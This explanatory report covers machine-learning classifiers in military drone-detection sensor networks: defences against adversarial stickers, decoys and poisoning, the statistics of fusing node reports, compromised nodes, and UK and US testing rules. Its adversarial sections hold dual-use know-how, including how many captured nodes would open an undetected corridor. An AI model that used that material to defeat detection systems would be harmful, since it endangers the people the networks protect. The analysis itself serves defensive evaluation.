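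An R of 0.64 is small. It is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so shifting 10,000 numbers by 0.02 each, as in the earlier example, gives a distance of 2, about three times R. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over the whole spectrogram would shift each number by only 0.0064.

The method is also slow on a small processor. The software can only estimate pA by counting labels, and it needs at least 29 copies, all with the same label, to establish with 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.9. At 0.2 seconds a copy, roughly the upper limit for the vehicle networks that Kimura and colleagues ran on a Raspberry Pi, classifying a two-second sample would take nearly six seconds.

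The certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same when a recording changes by less than R, but the label may still be wrong. The certificate does not cover a decoy, whose recording differs from a harmless one by far more than R. It also does not cover a large sticker, a new engine or a model that an enemy poisoned before anyone calculated pA.

### Checking a model against others and against known rules

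Gürel and colleagues' pipeline checks a network's answer against what people already know. A stop sign is an octagon, so if the main network reports a stop sign and a separate shape detector finds a rectangle, at least one of them is wrong. Some of the pipeline's rules give evidence for a label (if the lettering reads STOP, it is a stop sign), and others state what the label requires (if it is a stop sign, it must be an octagon).

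Each rule has a helper model and a weight *w*, which the software learns from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no question, each possible answer *o* gets a score

S(o) = b_o + w₁f₁(o) + w₂f₂(o) + …

where f is 1 if the answer agrees with a rule, or with the main network, and 0 if it does not, and b_o allows for how common the answer is. Softmax then turns the two scores into probabilities, as in an ordinary classifier. The more reliable a helper remains under attack, the more weight it gets.

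Gürel and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of good helpers grows. In the simplest case, the main network is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, both answers are equally common, and there are *n* helpers of each kind. If each helper points to the right answer with probability α where its rule applies, and to the wrong one with probability ε where it does not, then

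accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and five helpers of each kind, accuracy is at least 97%. A second theorem gives a condition under which the pipeline is certain to outperform the main network on its own. The condition is easier to meet with more helpers and harder when the main network is already good.

In the tests, the checks raised the ordinary network's accuracy on stop signs with stickers from 5% to 87.5%, and under the table's pixel attack from 43% to 72%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about one point. When the attack could change pixel values by up to 32, accuracy rose from 4% to 26%, which is still poor. The sticker scores are all multiples of 2.5%, so that test probably used about 40 images.

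The proof assumes that, given the true label, the models' errors are independent on both clean and attacked inputs. An enemy has a strong incentive to break this assumption by attacking several models at once. In the white-box tests, the attackers targeted only the main network. The black-box attackers used substitutes for the whole pipeline, but they did not have its weights.

Even so, rules are the only one of these defences that can work against decoys. A real tank weighs tens of tonnes, so a rule that the label "tank" requires strong ground vibration would expose an inflatable decoy to any network with a seismic sensor nearby. The enemy could drive something heavy alongside, but the decoy would then cost much more.

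### Where the defences stand now

The defence figures above date from 2021. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone methods, still lists robustness to spoofed and deceptive signals as an unsolved problem. American defence agencies have worked on it for years but have published more tools than measured results.

Shipp and colleagues wrote for a working group on assured AI that spans the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, although six of the seven authors worked for the Army. Their paper set out an agenda and reported no experiments. They mainly criticised research for defending the model and neglecting the rest of the chain, from data collection to deployment. They also warned that defences that do well on images often do poorly on other kinds of data, so results on road signs may not apply to microphones.

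DARPA started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) because existing defences protected only against specific attacks their designers had chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and in March 2024 Turek said that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. The programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists the publicly available tools, which include a testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a set of photographs of printed patterns in real scenes. Turek called the defences state of the art, but neither his remarks nor the programme page gives a figure for how well they work.

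SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to find out whether the attacks work in the field, a question GARD left open. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and then drones. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, also one of the working group's authors, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the surroundings, sensors and data links are weak points as well as the model.

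The design of DARPA's SABER programme addresses two gaps in the published tests. According to the *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much inside knowledge matters. The team must also consider effects on several sensors together, such as colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle.

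No exercise results seem to be public yet. BAE Systems won a 3.9 million dollar contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and Kitware (2026) announced a 4 million dollar contract in May for physical attacks and field tests. The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for the ground-vehicle exercises. If the schedule began with either contract, those exercises will run into the first half of 2027. The drone exercises will follow, and neither set will test a network of microphones.

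## Does combining many sensors correct their errors?

A fusion node can correct one node's mistake if other nodes detected the same event and did not make the same mistake. Three cheap nodes can outperform a much better single one if their errors are independent, but if they tend to make the same errors, their three reports may carry no more information than one. If an enemy controls some of the nodes, the combined result can be worse than a single report from a node the enemy does not control.

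### The best rule for independent reports

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best way to combine yes-or-no reports from nodes whose classifiers are already fixed. Let node *i* have detection rate Dᵢ and false alarm rate Fᵢ. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a drone after reports u₁ to uₙ:

P(drone | u₁…uₙ) / P(no drone | u₁…uₙ) = [P(drone) / P(no drone)] × [P(u₁…uₙ | drone) / P(u₁…uₙ | no drone)]

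The last factor depends on how all the nodes behave jointly, which is usually hard to know. It becomes simple if the nodes are conditionally independent. This means that, given that a drone is or is not there, a mistake by one node makes a mistake by another no more likely. The factor is then a product of one ratio per node, Dᵢ/Fᵢ for an alarm and (1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − Fᵢ) for a silence. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

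log odds of a drone = log prior odds + Σ log(Dᵢ/Fᵢ) over the alarms + Σ log((1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − Fᵢ)) over the silences

If one event in 1,000 is a drone, the log prior odds are −6.91. An alarm from the hypothetical node adds log(0.9/0.05) = 2.89, and silence adds log(0.1/0.95) = −2.25.

| Reports | Log odds | Probability of a drone |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm from one node | −4.02 | 1.8% |
| Two alarms from two nodes | −1.13 | 24% |
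| Two alarms and one silence | −3.38 | 3.3% |
| Three alarms | 1.76 | 85% |

Identical nodes all get the same weight, so the fusion node only has to compare the number of alarms with a cut-off. A two-out-of-three rule detects 97% of drones with a false alarm rate of 0.7%, beating the single node on both measures. The right cut-off still depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Two alarms out of three would meet the 1% threshold for sounding the village siren, but on a quiet night even three would fall short of the 90% threshold for firing the gun.

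The rule counts silence as evidence, which is correct only if the silent node could have picked up the drone. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) points out that sensors' coverage areas may overlap only partly, so a signal may reach some sensors and not others. A microphone two kilometres from a small electric drone raises an alarm 5% of the time whether or not the drone is there. Its silence should therefore add zero (log 1), and two alarms from its neighbours should give a 24% probability that a drone is present. A fusion node that used the standard rates would calculate 3.3%.

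The error rates also have to be right. In *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) list known error rates and fixed, conditionally independent decisions among the conditions for the rule to be optimal. If wind raises every node's false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, the probability that three alarms are correct falls to 42%, but a fusion node using the old rates still calculates 85%.

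*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a way to estimate each node's error rates in the field. The fusion node counts how often each node's reports agree with the combined decision of all the others. This works if the nodes' errors are independent. If most nodes make the same error, the combined decision is wrong, and a node that reported correctly is counted as wrong.

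### When nodes make the same mistake

If three nodes run the same model and it misclassifies the sound of a particular motorcycle as a drone, all three may report a drone. In the extreme case where the nodes always agree, the second and third reports add no information, so the probability of a drone after three alarms is 1.8%, the same as after one. The fusion node still calculates 85% because it assumes the reports are independent.

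Much weaker links between nodes also make three alarms less reliable evidence of a drone. If the three nodes give the same output on a random 1% of events and err independently on the rest, each node tested alone still has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so individual tests would not reveal the problem. The probability of three false alarms, however, rises fivefold, from 0.0125% to 0.062%, and the probability of a drone after three alarms falls from 85% to 54%. If the nodes give the same output on 10% of events, the probability of a drone after three alarms falls to 13%.

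Adding nodes cannot remove such errors. With the 1% link, a majority vote raises a false alarm on at least 0.05% of harmless events (5% of 1%), however many nodes vote. On a quiet night, a majority alarm is therefore at most 67% likely to be right.

Shared training data is an obvious cause of shared errors. Nodes of the same model have the same gaps, and nodes from different makers may too, if both makers trained on the same public recordings. In the Ukrainian drone test, even the best system, which combined two networks, missed many more drones in spring.

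Weather can link the errors of nodes that have nothing else in common. A strong wind across a valley masks the sound of a drone at every microphone at once. Because wind can be measured, the fusion node can remove much of this dependence if it uses the error rates for windy nights for every node. The SAPIENT format can carry weather information. According to Marshall and colleagues, a node can report rain that doesn't affect its own performance but may affect other sensors.

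Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, extended Chair and Varshney's rule to dependent reports by adding correlation coefficients for every pair of nodes, every group of three and so on. When all the coefficients are zero, the two rules are the same. Ten nodes have 1,013 such groups, and each group needs one coefficient for events with a drone and another for events without. Few armies will have enough recordings of real drones at all ten nodes to estimate these coefficients. If engineers also want to choose each node's own decision rule, Viswanathan and Varshney explain that finding the best solution for dependent observations is in general intractable.

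### Counting one report twice

A single alarm can also reach the fusion node by several routes. In the multi-hop networks that Abdelkader and colleagues describe, a node broadcasts its decision to the fusion node both directly and through chains of relays. The copies help recover the message over a poor link, but they all contain the same decision. A fusion node that counted three copies as decisions from three nodes would again calculate 85% instead of 1.8%.

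Each SAPIENT detection report has a unique identifier, so exact copies are easy to discard, but repeated detections of one object are harder to recognise. A node that cannot track objects gives every detection a new object identifier, so one passing motorcycle may appear to be several objects. A classifier that mistakes the motorcycle for a drone in one two-second sample will probably do so in the next, so the fusion node shouldn't treat the second report as fresh evidence.

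Layered networks can also count the same evidence more than once. A local fusion node may combine reports from three sensor nodes into a track and pass it to a higher level. If one of those sensor nodes also reports directly to the higher level, its alarm is counted twice there. When two fusion nodes exchange tracks, each may count its own track, returned by the other, as new evidence. The calculated confidence then rises with every exchange, even though no sensor has detected anything new.

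To avoid this, a fusion node needs a record of which sensor reports contributed to each track. SAPIENT provides two optional lists, one linking a fused report to its sources and one linking each source to the fused report. Where they are missing, the cautious choice is to use only the stronger of two possibly overlapping reports instead of adding them together. Using only one loses some evidence but avoids counting the shared evidence twice.

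### What different types of sensor can fix

A camera and a microphone usually fail for different reasons, such as darkness for the camera and a noisy generator for the microphone. If a camera has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, its alarm multiplies the odds of a drone by 80. On a quiet night, alarms from this camera and one invented microphone give a 59% probability of a drone, against 24% for alarms from two microphones. Most of that gain comes from the camera's low false alarm rate, but the assumption of independence is also easier to defend for this pair. *Enhancing Resilience in Distributed ML Inference Pipelines for Edge Computing* (Wu, Hanafy and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which combining several types of sensor raised accuracy by up to 10% over a single type.

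Sensors that work on different principles can still make related errors. A heavy lorry shakes the ground and makes a noise, so it may mislead a geophone and a microphone at once. Heavy rain can blur a camera's image and drown out the sound of a drone's engine. *Fusing Dependent Decisions for Hypothesis Testing With Heterogeneous Sensors* (Iyengar, Niu and Varshney, 2012) presents a fusion rule for such cases that uses a copula, a function that describes the dependence between quantities separately from how each one varies on its own. Engineers still have to choose the copula and fit it to data, so the method needs recordings of the same events from both sensors.

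Combining sensors does not help if an object resembles the target in every way the sensors measure. A friendly drone of the same type as the enemy's looks, sounds and moves the same way. Each extra sensor correctly raises the fusion node's confidence that the object is a drone, but does not help identify whose it is. Only a different kind of evidence, such as a flight plan or a coded radio reply, could do that.

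### Why confidence values do not simply add up

Yes-or-no reports discard information, since a barely detected drone and an unmistakable one are both reported as "drone". Nodes can send their confidence instead, which in principle allows better decisions. But confidence values from different makers' nodes are not on a common scale, even when they look alike.

Part of the difference comes from the share of drones in each maker's training recordings. The fusion node has to remove its effect from a stated confidence *c* before adding the real base rate:

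likelihood ratio = [c / (1 − c)] / [training odds of a drone]

On a quiet night, "drone, 0.82" from the earlier model, for which half the training examples were drones, meant a drone probability of only about 0.5%, below the siren's threshold. If a second maker trained its model on data in which one example in ten was a drone, the same report from that model multiplies the odds of a drone by 41 and gives a probability of 3.9%, which is above the threshold. Both classifiers may be perfectly calibrated for their own training mixtures.

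Poor calibration adds a further error. Suppose that two nodes each report 0.8, and that both makers trained and tested their classifiers on data in which half the events were drones. The second maker's reports at that level, however, are right only five times in ten. The first report multiplies the odds of a drone by 4, and the second carries no information. A fusion node that treats both as well calibrated multiplies the odds by 16. In a raid where one event in ten is a drone, it calculates a probability of 64% when the correct figure is 31%. Averaging the two reports would give 0.8, which is no better, because an average ignores both the base rate and the quality of each source.

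Abdelkader and colleagues warn that poor calibration can make a fusion node "unjustifiably confident". They recommend checking calibration separately for different devices, signal strengths, link conditions and event frequencies. An army could do this by recording confirmed events at its own sites and measuring how often reports at each confidence level are right for each maker and software version. It will have plenty of harmless events to learn from but may have few confirmed drones.

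A common message format lets systems read the numbers from different sensors, but it does not make those numbers comparable. In the 2023 SAPIENT specification by Marshall and colleagues, a node may give a confidence for its most likely class only, for every class, or for none. "Drone, 0.82" alone does not show whether the other 0.18 belongs to a motorcycle or a helicopter. The fields for detection and classification performance are also optional, but a node can update its detection and false alarm rates in its regular status reports, so a supplier who has measured them can send them.

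Some researchers try to set the weights automatically. IBM's *Federated Inference Using Self-Generated Policy* describes a demonstration, run on an experimental 5G network, in which nearby coalition bases pooled their classifiers' answers without having to share their data. Software chose each classifier's weight based on the circumstances. IBM published no accuracy figures with the description, so it is hard to judge whether the weights were good.

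### Nodes under enemy control

An enemy who captures a node and its encryption keys can send false reports in valid messages. SAPIENT has a status value for tampering, but a node under enemy control does not have to send it. According to BSI, BSI Flex 335 does not specify security solutions, so each system's builders have to choose their own.

Engineers call such nodes Byzantine, after a puzzle about treacherous generals. Marano, Matta and Tong (2009), in *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, asked how many it would take to make the fusion node useless. They assumed that the compromised nodes know whether the target is really there. The worst these nodes can do is stay silent when there is a drone and raise an alarm when there is none. The reports become worthless once alarms arrive equally often in both cases. For a share α of compromised nodes among the invented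 ones, this happens when

0.9(1 − α) = 0.05(1 − α) + α,

which gives α ≈ 46%.

*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) assumes instead that compromised nodes know only what their own classifiers report. Their most damaging strategy is to reverse every report, and the enemy then needs exactly half the nodes. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) gives the share for less consistent attackers as

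α = 1 / (P₁₀ + P₀₁),

where P₁₀ and P₀₁ are the probabilities that a node turns a silence into an alarm and an alarm into a silence. Nodes that reverse 70% of their reports would have to make up 71% of the network. At the critical share, the fusion node can do no better than rely on the base rate. In the running example, it would put the chance of a drone at 0.1% whatever reports came in.

More detailed reports from nodes can raise the critical share. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) finds that security improves greatly when nodes choose among many symbols instead of two. If each compromised node replaces its symbol with one of the others at random, the critical share is (M − 1)/M for M symbols, or 80% for five. But this result assumes that the attacker does not know the true situation. An enemy who has just launched a drone does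 know it, so the 46% figure is more relevant to air defence.

These proofs also assume that the nodes are identical and that errors not caused by an attacker are independent. Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli (2012), in *Robust detection in the presence of integrity attacks*, studied a harsher case, with a fixed number of measurements and an attacker who knows the truth and every measurement. The limit is again half the measurements. If the attacker can alter that many or more, the best protection against the worst case is to ignore all the measurements.

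In a large network, though, the result depends on the nodes near the drone, not on the share of all nodes that are compromised. Half of 14,000 nodes is 7,000, but only about three may be close enough to detect a particular drone. If one of those three reverses its reports, a two-out-of-three rule detects 83% of drones instead of 97%, and its false alarm rate rises from 0.7% to 9.3%. On a quiet night, the group's alarms are right 0.9% of the time, half as often as those of one honest node. An enemy who wants to open a corridor through the network therefore needs to capture only the nodes along it.

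The usual defence is to give nodes a reputation. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes fusion nodes that isolate any node whose reports depart from the statistics expected of honest ones. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) keeps separate trust scores, from 0 to 1, for each sensing device and each tracked object. A device's score depends on how well its information agrees with physical laws and with devices that are already trusted. If three trusted nodes track a drone as it passes a fourth that reports nothing, the fourth's score falls. The object's score matters because a false track can lead to a bad decision before anyone identifies the node that produced it.

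Reputation works well against a crude attacker. A node that reverses all its reports would label 95% of harmless events as drones and stand out within minutes. A node that behaves normally until a real drone arrives is much harder to catch. An honest node misses three drones in a row only once in 1,000 times, so three confirmed misses are strong evidence, but by then three drones have passed. Reputation can also penalise a node that is correct. If a new sensor is the only one that can detect a quiet electric drone, its correct alarms will conflict with all its neighbours' reports.

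### Lost nodes and broken links

A destroyed node and a node with nothing to report can look the same to the fusion node. If the fusion node treats a destroyed node's silence as a "no", the probability it infers from two neighbouring alarms again falls from 24% to 3.3%. SAPIENT nodes therefore send regular status reports and a "goodbye" before a planned shutdown. A destroyed node sends neither, so the fusion node needs a time limit after which it stops counting silence as evidence. A node that loses its connection tries to reconnect every 10 seconds.

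Links can also corrupt reports. If a link reverses a report with probability ε, Abdelkader and colleagues replace the node's detection rate D with ε + (1 − 2ε)D and adjust its false alarm rate in the same way. With ε at 5%, an alarm multiplies the odds that a target is present by 9 instead of 18, and three alarms give a probability of 43%. SAPIENT messages travel over TCP, an internet protocol that detects damaged data and resends it, so reports are more likely to be missing or late than reversed.

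The layout of the network determines how far a failure spreads. In a serial network, each node passes its conclusion to the next, and Viswanathan and Varshney note that one broken link in the middle degrades performance considerably. When nodes report directly to a fusion node, the failure of one has little effect on the others, but the fusion node is a single point of failure. In SAPIENT, the software and database through which all messages pass are also a single point of failure. A network without a fusion node avoids this weakness, but its nodes have to exchange several rounds of messages to agree, which takes time and creates more chances to count a report twice.

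Wu and colleagues studied failures in systems that spread several models across several small computers, for example with one detecting vehicles and another classifying them. When one computer fails, others take over its work and may become overloaded in turn. The average time that a request spends at one computer is

1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of requests it can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 30 a second, the delay is 0.1 seconds at 20 requests a second and 0.5 seconds at 28. At 30 or more, the queue grows without limit. A failure can therefore slow down systems that never used the failed computer but share one that took over its work.

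One remedy is to keep a smaller backup model ready, perhaps one with only a few broad classes. The backup must accept the same inputs and produce the same kind of output as the model it replaces. Missing sensors cause a similar problem, because many models expect a fixed set of inputs. A classifier that uses sound and vibration needs three versions, one for both sensors together and one for each alone, and a classifier with ten inputs would need 1,023. Wu and colleagues suggest training all the sensors' encoders to produce the same internal representation, so that the later stages keep working when one sensor replaces another, but this training takes a great deal of data.

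Their preliminary simulations sent 1,000 requests through two-stage image systems. The choice of processor for each stage changed response times and capacity by up to 1.5 times and mattered more than the choice of model. The simulations measured only speed, so they do not show how many more vehicles a system would miss while running on its backup.

Lost reports lower the detection rate, so testing only when all links work gives too favourable a result. Abdelkader and colleagues argue that tests should average over every combination of reports that might arrive, including none. If each report from the three invented nodes has a 90% chance of arriving, and the fusion node counts a missing report as no detection, the two-out-of-three rule detects 91% of drones instead of 97%. If an enemy jams half the reports, the rule detects 43%.

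Jamming is also most likely during an attack, so reports go missing most often when there is something to report. A fusion node that knows which nodes have dropped out can avoid counting their missing reports as evidence that no drone is present. It can also raise the prior odds of a drone when several neighbouring nodes drop out suddenly.

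## What do defence ministries require of learned components?

Britain and the United States both have written rules for learned components. These cover most of the failures described so far, including unfamiliar targets, compressed models and poisoned data, but contain almost no numbers. For example, they require a supplier to test the hypothetical microphone across the conditions in which it will work, but set no limit on how many drones it may miss.

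The main British text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice, which teams have to consider and apply as far as possible. Its examples of software in scope include programs that detect, recognise and identify objects for surveillance, so it applies to a microphone that only warns people as well as to one that helps aim a gun.

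The ministry calls the text "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it but must assess the extra risk. The ministry also committed to reviewing the text at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 edition was due by November 2026.

### From a requirement to a trained model

Software engineers normally break a requirement into smaller ones. The requirement "warn the village of drones" becomes a high-level requirement, such as reporting propeller drones within two kilometres, and then low-level requirements for how the code does this. Each of these has its own code and test, so an inspector can trace the links from the siren to the code and back. The inquiry into the Tornado's loss could examine the Patriot's criteria in this way.

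JSP 936 acknowledges that in machine learning these links often break at the lowest level. No part of a trained network corresponds to "do not mistake a motorcycle for a drone". Instead, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The recordings take the place of the missing low-level requirements. If none of them contains a motorcycle in low gear, the specification has a gap that nobody will find by reading the code.

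The high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed. The team must also analyse the hazards that AI introduces. Stating the required performance clearly, for example as a detection rate, is recommended but not mandatory. This is an odd priority, because without a stated rate nobody can tell whether a component has passed its tests.

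### How separate the data has to be

JSP 936 requires three separate sets of recordings. Developers train the model on the first and use the second, the test data, to decide when it has learned enough. A separate team uses the third, the verification data, to check the trained model. JSP 936 recommends but does not require collecting the verification data separately, instead of splitting one batch of recordings into three. It says this "should" be done "where possible".

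In the Ukrainian drone test by Vilhurin and colleagues, a supplier that met only the compulsory requirements could have stopped after the winter result and missed the much lower one in spring.

The data should also be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For accuracy, the ministry gives the example of training data from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the finished system, which is sensible because microphones differ so much. For balance, the text suggests that rare classes may need more than their real share of the training data so that the model learns to recognise them.

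This advice is reasonable for something as rare as a drone, but following it inflates the model's stated confidence. The text also recommends that models give measures of uncertainty that users can understand. A team that follows both recommendations has to correct the confidence for the real base rate, or the uncertainty measure will mislead users.

### Inside and outside the operational design domain

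Testing must cover the operational design domain (ODD), including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. An ODD with four seasons, three wind speeds, five types of drone and four distances has 240 combinations, even without counting differences in background noise. JSP 936 recommends that the team report how much of the ODD its tests covered, which lets a buyer see the gaps. It does not specify how many combinations the team has to test.

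The team must also analyse any difference between the test set-up and the operational system, such as different processors. Compression can lower accuracy, so testing the full-size model on a laptop would not establish how accurate a compressed version is in operation.

The team must demonstrate that the component behaves safely on inputs outside its operational design domain. Which behaviour is safe depends on how the output is used. If a node stops reporting when it detects an unfamiliar sound, this is fairly safe when its output triggers a gun, because the gun doesn't fire. If the output triggers a siren, people may be left in the open without a warning. The ministry distinguishes between "fail safe" and "fail operational" behaviour, and leaves the choice to careful consideration in each case. For a warning network, reporting an "unknown object" is probably safer than reporting nothing.

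The requirement is also impossible to meet fully, because no detector can recognise every kind of novel input. A team can demonstrate safe behaviour only for the unfamiliar inputs it has tried, so a claim of compliance is informative only if it comes with a list of those inputs.

Once the sensors are in use, someone must monitor the system's performance, and monitor the environment to check that the system is still inside its ODD. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, an expert should make additional checks on its output. The text requires an "appropriate" rate of monitoring but gives no figure. A node can easily measure wind and temperature, but evidence that a new type of drone has arrived is more likely to come from intelligence reports or wreckage.

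### Enemies and suppliers

Security analysis must cover both ordinary breaches and attempts to make the AI give wrong answers. JSP 936 names misleading inputs and poisoned data, and requires the origin of all training and test data to be documented. A library of drone sounds without a history for each recording would not meet this requirement.

The ministry requires the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops in-house. It admits that this confidence is harder to establish than with ordinary software, and that its own teams may have to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence. Teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence. Suppliers that build on third-party software must give compelling arguments that it does not undermine confidence in the result. Such software would include the public libraries and models that many small classifiers use.

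These rules require much more than the self-certification that sensor makers carry out under SAPIENT. Under JSP 936, a maker would need evidence to support the error rates it declares for its node.

Foreign systems must meet an additional requirement. If Britain bought Ukraine's Sky Fortress, the Responsible AI Senior Officer in the organisation concerned, or a delegate, would have to be satisfied that it met British policy. This includes a written statement of ethics assurance. The contract "should" consider access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model, but this is not mandatory. A buyer without that access will struggle to check the training data, which hold the missing low-level requirements.

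### When AI is ruled out

Under JSP 936, "AI must not be adopted" where vague requirements, lost traceability or unpredictable behaviour create too much risk. The document does not define how much risk is too much, and it explicitly declines to provide a scale of dependability. Confidence in the system must match how much people rely on it, and the risk owner must judge whether the evidence is adequate. Two risk owners could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same acoustic network while both following the rules.

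Comparing the AI with whatever it replaces can help the team judge its risk. The team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This works if a classifier replaces a sentry whose performance has been measured. A village that had no warning before offers no useful baseline, because any detector will miss fewer drones than no detector and raise more false alarms.

Two older standards apply when a component is safety-related. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for a whole system, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers the software inside it. According to JSP 936, the software standard addresses machine learning but not other kinds of AI, so it can cover a trained sensor classifier. A gun's sensor is plainly safety-related, and a warning sensor probably is too, because people who rely on it may stay out of their shelters when it gives no warning.

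The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, has been more candid about the limits of such standards. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) identifies low-level requirements and their verification as a main difference between AI and ordinary software. It says it is "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about resolving such differences without architectural mitigation, which means arranging the rest of the system so that an error in the AI does less harm.

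One such arrangement is a safety monitor, a conventional program that limits the system's behaviour. For a gun, engineers could write a short program that blocks firing whenever an aircraft gives a valid friendly reply or a target flies faster than any drone. An inspector can trace and test every line of it. The monitor can stop some false alarms from killing people, but it cannot detect a drone that the classifier has missed. It also depends on its inputs, so the friendly-reply rule would not have protected the Tornado, which gave no reply because its equipment had failed.

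The notice recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, within a defined ODD. It also states that testing an AI component in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible, and that testing is no substitute for sound development. JSP 936's requirement to test across the ODD can therefore only mean testing a well-chosen sample of conditions, supported by evidence about how the developers built the model. The next section covers the statistics of how large that sample must be.

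The notice is guidance on aircraft and air traffic equipment, so it would cover a microphone on a telephone pole only if the microphone's output fed into one of these. The notice's reasoning still applies to the microphone, and on one point the notice is stricter than JSP 936, because under it performance targets for AI components "must be clearly defined".

### The American test manual

The closest American equivalent is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.101, 2024). Organisations other than the developer run operational tests in realistic conditions. The manual applies to AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons. It concentrates on supervised learning (training on labelled examples), so it suits sensor classifiers well. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature.

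The manual requires four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another, and share a third set with the testers. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must not contain any example from the other three sets, and it must represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples. This is firmer than the British wording, "where possible". However, clips from the same recording can still appear in both the test set and the other sets, because they count as different examples. To prevent this, testers have to separate the data by recording, as Vilhurin and colleagues did.

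The manual also has firmer rules on access, requiring the programme manager to make sure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. The evaluation must cover the whole system, including its operators and the effects of compressing a model for other hardware. Testers must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, something the Patriot crew had about a minute to do.

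Each test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are right. Accuracy and precision depend heavily on how common drones are in the test data. If half the test clips are drones, the invented node's precision is about 95%, but on a quiet night only 1.8% of its alarms are right. Accuracy is even less helpful on a quiet night, because the node labels 95% of events correctly while a broken node that never reports anything scores 99.9%.

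A tester could satisfy the manual and still publish the 95% figure. Measuring how closely the test data matches the operational environment would prevent this, but the manual suggests it only as an example and does not require it.

Live-fire evaluation, which examines how well a system survives attack, must include data poisoning, evasion and interrogation. The manual uses "evasion" to mean deceiving a model, and interrogation means querying a model to obtain information from it. An enemy who has taken a node off its pole can query its model without time pressure.

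The manual goes further than JSP 936 on changes to a network. The test strategy must identify the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as the system evolves, for example when it gains new sensors or data feeds. Each programme's manager must also set that programme's own criteria for new tests after fielding. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing cover the earlier tests that engineers run while building a system, and are advisory.

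### Sensors that inform and sensors that feed weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets additional rules for weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms and anything else that is not a weapon system. Whether the directive covers an acoustic classifier therefore depends on what the classifier's output controls.

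| What the classifier's output does | DoDM 5000.101 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds a siren | Applies | Does not apply |
| Suggests targets to a gun crew, which chooses | Applies | Applies if the sensor is part of the weapon system; no senior review |
| Directs a supervised gun that fires by itself at drones attacking a staffed base | Applies | Applies; no senior review |
| Directs a weapon that selects and attacks vehicles by itself, away from any such defence | Applies | Applies; senior review before development and again before fielding |

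In a senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. The exemption in the third row, the most relevant to drone defence, covers operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, not people, to stop a sudden or massed attack. The weapon need not stand at the base it defends, so the exemption extends to networked defences. A turret like Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, linked to a network of microphones around an American base, would probably qualify.

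The exemption makes practical sense, because a drone attack leaves no time to deliberate over each target. But it depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage, and a weapon that misclassifies its target engages something else. In 2003 the Patriot crew believed they were firing at a missile. The exemption removes the extra review from the kind of defence in which an identification error is most likely to kill friendly aircrew.

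Whichever row the weapon belongs to, testers still have to try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They also have to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data, which is useful against new types of drone. The directive defines failure broadly, to include jamming, decoys and mistakes by operators.

The directive defines success more loosely. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, rather than avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the establishment of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

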